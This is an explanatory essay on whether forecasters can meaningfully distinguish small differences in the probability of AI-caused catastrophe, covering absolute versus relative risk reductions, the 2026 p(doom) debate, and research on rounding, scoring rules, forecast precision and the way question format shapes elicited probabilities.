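# Can forecasters tell small differences in catastrophic AI risk apart?

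## What it means to say that a policy cuts extinction risk by one percent

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people without ending humanity. Proposals to lower the risk include safety rules for AI developers, limits on the pace of development, international treaties and more money for safety research. Few people expect any single measure to remove the danger, so advocates tend to describe the benefit of a policy as a reduction in the probability of extinction, by one percent, say, or a tenth of a percent. With more than eight billion people at stake, even a change of that size could matter more than most other things a government or charity might do. Whether anyone can judge so small a change depends partly on what the claim means.

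The claim compares two futures, one without the policy and one with it:

policy effect = P(catastrophe | no policy) − P(catastrophe | policy in force)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given that". Each term is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event assuming something else is true. The term for the world without the policy is the baseline risk. The subtraction makes sense only if both forecasts concern the same event over the same period. Forecasters must also specify what "no policy" means. A treaty might cut the risk a good deal compared with no regulation, but hardly at all compared with the national laws that would have passed in its place.

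The baseline risk also differs from people's overall estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. That estimate averages the risks with and without the policy, weighted by how likely the policy is. If the risk is 10% without a treaty and 9% with one, and the treaty has an even chance of coming into force, the overall estimate is 9.5%. Anyone who uses 9.5% as the baseline will calculate that the treaty cuts the risk by half a percentage point, which is half the true effect.

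### Two readings of "one percent"

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. A policy that "cuts the risk by one percent" might bring it down to 9%, a fall of one percentage point. It might instead remove one hundredth of the risk, which leaves 9.9%. That is a 1% relative reduction, and it is ten times smaller. How far apart the two readings lie depends on the baseline:

| Baseline risk | After a cut of one percentage point | After a 1% relative reduction |
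|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 0.5% | impossible | 0.495% |

Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would eliminate it if the baseline is 1%, and is impossible if the baseline is 0.5%. A relative reduction is always possible, but we can't tell how many lives are at stake without knowing the baseline.

To avoid the ambiguity, people who compare projects to reduce existential risk often borrow a unit from finance, the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. The fall from 10% to 9% is 100 basis points, and the fall from 10% to 9.9% is 10. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a simple model to estimate that one additional career in the field averts 49 microdooms, about half a basis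 point. The model assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20%, and its result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

In ordinary prose, writers seldom specify whether a reduction in risk is absolute or relative, so the reader has to work it out from the arithmetic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Gowers discussed a new institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He wrote that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is about 0.1% of the world's population, so the reduction has to be an absolute one of 0.1 percentage points. A relative reduction of 0.1% from a 10% baseline would save about 800,000. Both figures are expected values, or averages over what might happen, so the eight million represents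 a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) contains the best-known argument of this form. It supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Bostrom then considers a cut in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point", which is a probability of 10^-8. Multiplying the two gives 10^8, or a hundred million, lives. Bostrom states the unit explicitly, but it hardly matters here because the result would still be enormous if it were ten times larger or smaller.

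A funder who uses a threshold to choose projects can make the wrong decision by confusing absolute and relative reductions in risk. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calculated how much a project must reduce existential risk to be ten times as good a use of money as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. For a risk-neutral funder, the reduction had to be more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Suppose a billion-dollar project is expected to cut a 10% risk "by 0.1%". The project meets the threshold if that means a tenth of a percentage point, which is 10 basis points, but not if it means 0.1% of the original risk, which is one basis point.

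The period the cut covers matters as much as the unit. Bostrom's sum includes lives over a billion years, so the cut has to apply to the chance that humanity ever loses that future. A policy that makes the next decade safer but leaves later dangers unchanged achieves much less. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates inflate the value of reducing risk, by quoting Bostrom's passage. It also matters whether the number refers to the risk from AI or from all causes. Removing a 1% risk from AI lowers the total by a full percentage point if nothing else threatens humanity, but by only half a point if other, independent dangers have a 50% chance of causing extinction anyway.

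### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). People in Silicon Valley call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

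Two articles changed Hubinger's 10% estimate when they reported it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low, and presented the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's own sentence, as the economics writer Tim Harford quoted it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), had no such condition. Adding the condition turns an overall forecast, which already allows for whatever safeguards Hubinger expects, into something like a baseline risk. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but changed the deadline to 2030 a few lines later.

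People also mean different events by the word. Scribner noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk" from AI at around 80%, according to Wright's *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026). That need not conflict with the later ten-year figure, because the earlier one had no such limit and Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. But the difference between the two figures would be meaningless for the same reasons.

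Critics objected to the numbers themselves. Gold (2026) wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one, yet a percentage from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate. Shendruk called p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. Some of the people who supply the figures partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner). Wright reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the chance is above zero but has never known how to put an exact number on it.

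The standard defence of such percentages is *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, two years before the quarrel. He notes that everybody accepts statements such as "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". Words like "probably" express a degree of likelihood, and a percentage states it more clearly. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, though a space agency might act differently at each. Some people object that giving a number implies knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. Alexander replies that the right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that somebody has biased in a direction you don't know. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and one can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

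That reply works among people who know the convention. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) sympathised with some of the critics' complaint because most listeners do not know the convention. They usually meet probabilities in rain forecasts, surgical statistics and polls, so they assume that a researcher's 20% also came from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted to guessing would be angry even if the guess was sincere. The argument continued in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), disputed Alexander's estimates of the chance of human extinction by AI, which range from one in five to one in three.

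Nearly all of this concerned the level of risk, but a claim about a policy's effect also requires telling apart levels that may be very close. Alexander's essay defends fairly fine distinctions as well as the broad one between 5% and 25%. It cites studies of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, which found that events they gave a probability such as 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. But such a study needs many events with known outcomes, and one can accept its result and still doubt that anybody can tell a 10% risk of extinction from 9%, let alone from 9.9%.

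### Keeping score

Gold complains that a track record is missing. Forecasters have three common ways to describe a good one, and all of them need questions whose outcomes are known.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events and 20 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. If 18 had occurred, 9% would have been the better number. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

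The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It differs most from the Brier score when the forecast probability is near zero. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores, using natural logarithms, are about −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. The choice between the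 two rules therefore matters a good deal for rare catastrophes.

Neither rule makes much of the differences at issue in the policy claim, at least on a single question:

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 9.9% | 0.0098 | 0.8118 | −0.104 | −2.313 |
| 9% | 0.0081 | 0.8281 | −0.094 | −2.408 |

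### Three tests of whether two probabilities are distinguishable

Two probabilities are distinguishable if some stated test can tell them apart. People who argue about small differences in risk often have different tests in mind, and the same two probabilities might be distinguishable by one test but not by another.

One test is whether a forecaster's precise numbers predict outcomes more accurately than rounded ones would. A researcher can take a long record of forecasts on resolved questions, round each forecast to the nearest 10%, for example, and score the record again. If the score gets no worse, the extra precision did not improve accuracy. This test measures granularity, meaning how finely a forecaster can usefully divide the scale from 0 to 100%. Because the test uses only resolved questions, applying the result to human extinction requires a further argument.

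We can also check whether different forecasters, asked for the risk with and without a policy, arrive at the same difference. If one puts the baseline at 50% and another at 5%, and both expect a treaty to reduce the risk by one percentage point, they agree on the absolute effect. But the first expects the treaty to remove a fiftieth of the risk, and the second expects it to remove a fifth. If both expected it to remove a fifth, they would agree on the relative reduction and differ tenfold in percentage points. Forecasters can therefore agree on the effect under one reading of "one percent" and disagree under the other. Neither kind of agreement guarantees that the shared number is right, since forecasters who have read the same arguments can make the same mistake.

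A one-point difference in extinction risk is hardest to check against outcomes. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. For the death of all humans, Harford remarks, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened, and survival is the likelier result whether the risk is 9% or 10%. A policy's effect is also hard to check because the world either adopts the policy or doesn't, so only one of the two conditional forecasts can be compared with an outcome. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which reviews ways to decide how much a reduction in risk should cost, lists randomized trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. That leaves indirect evidence from smaller disasters and earlier warning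 signs, which people survive to record, and it is an open question how much can be learned from it about a gap of one percentage point.

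## Whether finer probabilities are more accurate: the rounding tests

Foreign policy analysts were arguing about precise probabilities long before anyone estimated the risk from AI. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Intelligence agencies have mostly continued to use words instead of numbers. Mark Lowenthal, the author of a leading intelligence textbook, asked what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

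In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran the rounding test on a large record of numerical forecasts, rounding them to steps wide enough to imitate vague language. They describe their study as the first systematic test of whether this kind of precision has any value.

### The forecasts and the rounding

The forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date, and could change their forecasts until the question closed. Friedman and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. The project had randomly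 assigned some of these people to teams and others to work alone, and had given a random subset an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it labeled the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".

The researchers coarsened the forecasts by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. A forecast on a boundary, such as 50% with two bins, is assigned at random to the bin above or below. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven correspond to a series of terms from "remote" to "almost certain".

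The 888,328 forecasts are far from independent, because one surprising election result can make thousands of them inaccurate at once. So the researchers made the question their unit of analysis. For each question, they calculated a group's average Brier score before and after rounding, which reduced the sample to at most 380 observations. They expressed the loss of accuracy as a proportion of the original score, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 is a 25% loss.

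One limitation is that nobody in the tournament had to forecast in words or on a seven-point scale. The researchers rounded the numbers afterwards, and people who know they have only seven options might think differently from the start. The researchers defend rounding by arguing that nobody can score a phrase like "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stands for.

### What rounding cost

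| Group | Brier score before rounding | Loss with seven bins | Loss with three bins | Loss with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, mean | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| All forecasters, median | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone, mean | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams, mean | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
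| Superforecasters, median | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Two or three bins are clearly too few, even for untrained people working alone. With seven bins, most forecasters lose very little accuracy. The mean loss of 1.9% for all forecasters is not statistically significant, although the median loss of 1.2% is.

The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous because their Brier scores were so small to begin with. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, for a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding to seven bins turns the 2% into 7.1% and raises the score to 0.0051, a loss of nearly 1,200%. If another forecaster gives a 30% chance to an event that does not happen, rounding turns the 30% into 35.7% and raises the score from 0.09 to about 0.128. That increase is eight times as large in absolute terms but is a loss of only 42%. A few questions on which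 superforecasters were nearly certain and right can therefore raise their mean loss a lot, so the medians are a better guide. The superforecasters' median loss of 10.2% on a score of 0.032 is about 0.003, and the median loss for forecasters in general, 1.2% on a score of 0.121, is about 0.0015. On that rough comparison, rounding to seven bins hurt superforecasters about twice as much as it hurt forecasters in general.

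The researchers also tried the seven unequal bins that the US Director of National Intelligence has recommended since 2015. The lowest of these ends at 5%, compared with 14% for equal bins. With the unequal bins, the superforecasters' mean loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%, so most of the loss from equal bins must have come from moving near-certain forecasts away from the ends of the scale. Narrower bins at the ends require wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely", and Friedman and colleagues note that the change made a majority of forecasts worse even though the average loss fell.

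### How many bins a forecaster can use

The researchers also calculated a "threshold of estimative precision", which measures granularity more finely than comparing two, three and seven bins. They rounded all the forecasts on a single question into two bins and tested whether the median loss was significantly greater than zero. If it was, they tried three bins, then four, and so on. The threshold is the smallest number of bins at which the test no longer detects a loss. For example, a threshold of six means that rounding into five bins made the forecasts on that question measurably worse, but rounding into six did not.

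Across the 375 questions with enough data, the average threshold was 6.1 bins, each about 16 percentage points wide. The threshold varied a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and was above seven bins for 42% of them. Neither a question's region nor its topic predicted the threshold well.

The same procedure gives a threshold for each person. The average superforecaster's threshold was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Ordinary forecasters had much lower thresholds. In the study's simplest regression, the predicted threshold for a man of average age and accuracy who never became a superforecaster is about 3.6 bins.

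Accuracy strongly predicted a person's threshold. An improvement of one standard deviation in the Brier score went with 1.6 to 1.8 more bins. Answering more questions added about one bin per standard deviation, the hour of training about two thirds of a bin, and working in a team about half a bin. Education, numeracy, two tests of reasoning and two measures of thinking style predicted almost nothing once the regressions controlled for accuracy. Numeracy may still help people become accurate, however. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), a chapter by the same five researchers, reports that better forecasters in the project scored higher on tests of numeracy and intelligence.

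The effect of practice is also ambiguous. When a forecaster answers more questions, the statistical test has more data and can detect smaller losses in accuracy, so the forecaster's threshold depends partly on the amount of data. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from real gains through experience.

### Do people who use finer numbers forecast better?

Most of the forecasts were round numbers. Multiples of ten made up 49%, and other multiples of five another 25%. The remaining quarter or so were numbers like 3%, 12% or 88%. People round similarly in surveys. According to Mellers and colleagues, the average forecaster used 22 different values in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. For comparison, there are 21 multiples of five from 0% to 100%.

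*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, makes the stronger claim that forecasters who used multiples of ten were less accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were in turn less accurate than those who used single percentage points. Econlib (2015), an economics site, quoted the passage in its review. But careful people may both forecast well and use finer numbers. One Econlib reader pointed out that anyone who averages other people's estimates will get a more accurate and less round number. In the regressions of Friedman and colleagues, the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten had no significant effect on the threshold once skill, practice and training were included. Writing 12% instead of 10% does not by itself make anyone a better forecaster. The reviewer thought the pattern could easily reverse if it became widely known, and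 another reader explained that people would start quoting three decimal places to sound credible.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate, but rounding to the nearest five did not. This article is the research behind a stronger, often repeated claim in the same passage of the book, that superforecasters lost accuracy even when Barbara Mellers, a psychologist on the project, rounded their forecasts to the nearest five points. The later chapter by Mellers and colleagues mentions only rounding to tens and to thirds. Because rounding to tens leaves eleven possible values, they conclude that superforecasters can reliably make at least twelve distinctions, close to the average threshold of 11.3 bins.

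### When a loss is too small to detect

The physician Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding can reduce accuracy even when nobody detects the loss. If he is right, these results don't show that superforecasters can distinguish only about eleven levels of probability, that ordinary people can distinguish only about four, and that anything finer adds nothing, although that is a natural way to read them.

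Lewis doubts that a superforecaster can reliably tell 42% from 43%. But the last digit still carries some information if events that superforecasters put at 42% happen slightly less often than events they put at 43%, even if no existing record is long enough to show it for that pair. Lewis would find it strange if people had a fixed number of evenly spaced levels in their heads and acquired more as they improved. More plausibly, everybody's estimates contain some error, and better forecasters' estimates contain less. Someone who hesitates between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% might sensibly say 12%, and rounding that to 10% would remove the sign that they were also considering a higher number.

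Lewis points out that the losses from rounding grow steadily as the bins get wider and as the forecasters get better, as one would expect if finer rounding also reduced accuracy, but by too little to measure. Superforecasters also like to use numbers between multiples of five. If they could only distinguish probabilities in steps of five points, this habit would just add noise to their forecasts, and it would be one of the few things they do worse than ordinary people.

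If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability is moved by some distance, the expected Brier score rises by the square of that distance. For forecasts spread evenly along the scale, rounding to the nearest ten points raises the average score by about 0.0008, and rounding to the nearest five points raises it by about 0.0002. The superforecasters' average score was 0.093, so rounding to five points would worsen it by around 0.2%. In practice the loss would be smaller still, because about three quarters of the tournament's forecasts were already multiples of five. A study with a few hundred questions could easily miss a loss of that size. The same arithmetic also counts against defenders of precision, because whatever information the last digit carries hardly improves the score.

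Lewis argues against dismissing such gains as trivial. Suppose a funder considering famine relief in South Sudan would choose differently at a 12% risk of famine than at 10%. The funder should first study the risk further, since the decision depends on it. If there is no time, or further study does not help, the funder should still use the unrounded estimate, because it is slightly more accurate on average. Rounding 12% to 10% also introduces an error of one sixth into every later calculation that multiplies by the number.

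Among forecasters as a whole, rounding sometimes improved accuracy at the ends of the scale, so Lewis's claim that removing digits definitely should not improve forecasts that contain some signal is too strong. Replacing a forecast with the midpoint of a wide bin removes detail, but it also moves extreme forecasts towards the middle, which can correct overconfidence by accident. If events that people put at 1% actually happen 5% of the time, rounding 1% to 7% brings the forecast closer to the true rate. A better correction would raise all the low forecasts while keeping them in order, which would preserve whatever the forecaster knew about which risks were larger.

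Instead of rounding, Lewis proposes that people give their best estimate and say how resilient it is, meaning how far they would expect it to move with more thought or evidence. For example, someone might give a 12% chance of famine and add that they would expect their estimate to move by six percentage points with another five hours of work. They could also compare their estimate with what better forecasters would say, by giving 12% and a 95% chance that the median superforecaster would be between 0 and 45%. Lewis admits that this isn't worth doing when telling a friend what time you will be back from the shops.

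For estimates of extinction risk, the proposal has an advantage over a probability alone, because part of it can be checked in time to be useful. A forecaster who expects their estimate to move by six points after five hours of work can do the work and see whether it does. Over many such estimates, we can learn whether the forecaster judges their own uncertainty well. This checks only whether an opinion is stable, and a stable opinion can be wrong. An advocate of an AI policy would also need to state the resilience of the policy's estimated effect separately from that of the baseline risk. More evidence might move someone's baseline from 10% to 20% without much changing how many percentage points they expect a treaty to remove.

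### Other platforms and other ways to measure precision

The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to equal bins because they group very different probabilities near 0 or 100%. If bins are five points wide, 96% and 99.99999% are treated as being as close as 51% and 55%, though the chance of failure is one in 25 at 96% and one in ten million at 99.99999%. This matters a great deal for small risks, because a bin from 0 to 5% puts a serious danger together with a negligible one.

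In niplav's view, a better scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, using natural logarithms, the step from 10% to 9% is 0.12, and the step from 1% to 0.1% is 2.3. For this test, niplav added random noise to the log-odds of each forecast instead of rounding it, and widened the noise until the average log score had fallen by 0.01. The width needed was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasts and 1.28 for its prediction markets. It was 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and 1.19 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. In niplav's interpretation, a smaller width means finer forecasts, so Metaculus's were the finest of the four.

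These widths measure how extreme a set of forecasts is, because noise lowers the log score less near 0 and 100%. They do not measure what forecasters know. Noise that is equally likely to push the log-odds up or down lowers the score by the same amount on average whether or not the event happens. For example, moving the log-odds of a 90% forecast up or down by one lowers the score by an average of 0.047 in either case. Someone who had assigned the same probabilities at random would therefore get the same width.

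Rounding does not have this defect, because its effect on the score depends on what happened. Another blogger, tenthkrige, had earlier converted Metaculus forecasts to odds and rounded them. From the resulting graph, niplav judged that the crowd's forecast began to lose accuracy when rounded to multiples of somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The "Metaculus prediction", an aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records, began to lose accuracy between 0.25 and 0.5. These are rough readings from a graph, but they fit the tournament results, in which better forecasts also lost more accuracy when rounded.

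Readers who commented on *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* questioned whether a forecaster has one fixed level of precision. The measured precision depends on the scoring rule and on how much loss counts as negligible. A drop of 0.01 in the log score is an arbitrary threshold, and so is the 5% significance level used to get the figure of 11.3 bins.

### How far the results reach toward AI risk

Suppose again that the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that a policy might cut it to 9% or to 9.9%. All three numbers fall in the lowest of the seven equal bins, 0 to 14%. Friedman and colleagues broke down the losses by the size of the original forecast. The lower half of the scale is enough to show the pattern, because a 10% chance that something happens is also a 90% chance that it doesn't.

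| Original forecast | All forecasters, Brier score | All forecasters, log score | Superforecasters, Brier score | Superforecasters, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | −0.5% | −7.5% | 32.2% | 55.0% |
| 15–28% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| 29–42% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

These are median losses from rounding to seven bins, and a negative figure means that rounding helped. Superforecasters lost more from rounding forecasts below 14% than from rounding anywhere else on the scale, so their low forecasts contained real information about which unlikely events were more likely than others. For forecasters as a whole, replacing every low number with 7% slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by more. The mean Brier score still got worse, by 3.4%, so ordinary forecasters' low numbers had some value. Anyone relying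 on the difference between a 3% risk and a 10% risk therefore has good reason to ask who produced the numbers.

Even the superforecasters' result concerns a much coarser distinction than the policy claim does. It shows that they lose accuracy when 1% and 13% are both rounded to 7%, which could easily be true even if they couldn't tell 10% from 9%. The finer tests don't show that they can, either. The average threshold in those tests implies bins nine points wide, and the published comparison found no significant loss of accuracy from rounding to the nearest five points. By Lewis's argument, a good forecaster's choice of 9% over 10% probably still carries a little information, but these experiments do not demonstrate it.

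This study provides no evidence about forecasts below 1%. The researchers changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which affected 19% of the data, to avoid log scores of minus infinity. The Brier score doesn't require this change, but it barely differs between forecasts of 0% and 1%. It is therefore an open question whether forecasters can tell a 0.5% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk, a fivefold difference.

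Another obstacle is that the forecasts looked only a short way ahead, coming on average 76 days before the question closed. The researchers set aside the easiest cases, which were near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks, and divided the rest into three groups by how far ahead they looked. Finer probabilities were more accurate in each group, so the result does not depend on last-minute certainty. But the researchers say their data cannot describe forecasts that look several years ahead, as most claims about AI catastrophe do. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock reports that in his earlier research the accuracy of experts' predictions declined towards chance by about five years out.

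Friedman and colleagues think their result applies beyond foreign policy. International affairs involve many interacting causes, no generally accepted theory and little tidy data, so if precision improves accuracy there, it may well do so in medicine, law and climate science, where analysts have more to go on. That argument extends the result from a harder subject to easier ones, whereas AI catastrophe shares the difficulties of foreign policy and adds others. Nobody has seen a case, and no forecaster has had the feedback that tournament players received every few months. The tournament's questions were also about events that had never happened before, such as the fall of a particular dictator, but forecasters could start from how often other dictators had fallen.

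A reader's comment on *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* illustrates why such a record matters. Alice watches somebody put 52 marbles into an urn, 17 of them red, and says that the chance of drawing a red one is 32.69%. Bob also says 32.69%, but for no reason. They get the same score whatever colour is drawn, so with one urn the only way to tell their forecasts apart is to ask how they arrived at the number. Over many urns, Alice's forecasts would score better than Bob's, and rounding hers would measurably worsen her score.

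## How question format and rounding habits shape small probabilities

The rounding tests use the number a forecaster wrote down, which for a small risk can depend heavily on elicitation, the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated probability. On a New York Times podcast, an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan answered that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Khan gave 15% as an optimistic answer, whereas Hubinger's "above 10%" made headlines as a warning.

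Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), retells this exchange from memory in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). FRI studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. A survey FRI ran alongside the tournament produced the most striking evidence so far that the form of a question can change the answer.

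### One sample, two formats

FRI recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them to estimate the same risks as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger at first thought FRI could have surveyed random people online instead of running the tournament.

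FRI then surveyed the same sample again with a different version of the questions. Respondents first read ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

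| Median answer | Percentage format | "1 in X" format with examples | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the response format and the examples changed together. Karger mainly wanted to know whether examples of rare events would change people's forecasts. He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The probabilities of rare events are awkward to write as percentages (the lightning figure is about 0.0003%), which may be why FRI used "1 in X" for both the examples and the answers. The respondents had also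 already answered once, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first number was too high.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about what caused the tiny answers. One blamed the format, because people usually see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and odds used for things like lotteries. Another expected a list full of tiny probabilities to matter more, and proposed an experiment. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and the other would see "1 in X" examples of fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a fair die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). If only the group with rare examples gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible.

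FRI has run part of such a test. It removed the lowest examples from the list and asked again, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger is unsure whether these respondents are badly calibrated or are trying to say that the risk is as low as anything on the list, but either way they took their number from the examples FRI gave them.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) provides cleaner evidence. A risk ladder is a display of familiar risks that helps people see where a new one might fit. In three experiments, participants estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, whether or not people saw comparison risks. Seeing the comparisons also reduced gross overestimates of rare events. Format and examples therefore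 probably both contributed to FRI's result. The experiments don't show how much each contributed, because they concerned ordinary hazards and the two scales named here are not percentages.

Even the size of the numbers in a ratio affects how likely an event seems. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its probability is given as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200".

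An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The public sample may also have been unusually weak. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the public scored far below the tournament's participants on the short-run questions that have since resolved. But the reader who had blamed the format pointed out that, with a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude, superforecasters' estimates could drop by a factor of a thousand and they would still be much less susceptible to the format than the public. When Karger discussed the survey in September 2024, FRI had not yet tried the second format on either the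 experts or the superforecasters.

### The lowest answer available, and the habit of rounding

Sometimes forecasters can't enter the probability they have in mind. In the forecasting study behind *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), experts gave probabilities for 166 geopolitical events to two decimal places, so the smallest nonzero probability they could give was 0.01, or 1%.

If an expert in such a study believes that an event has a 0.2% chance, the best entry depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, entering 0% adds 0.000004 to the expected penalty compared with entering 0.2%, while entering 1% adds 0.000064, so the expert should enter 0%. Under the log score, entering 0% risks a score of minus infinity, so the expert should enter 1%. If the organisers switched from the Brier score to the log score, the recorded forecast for every belief between zero and 0.5% would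 change from 0% to 1%, even though the beliefs themselves had not changed.

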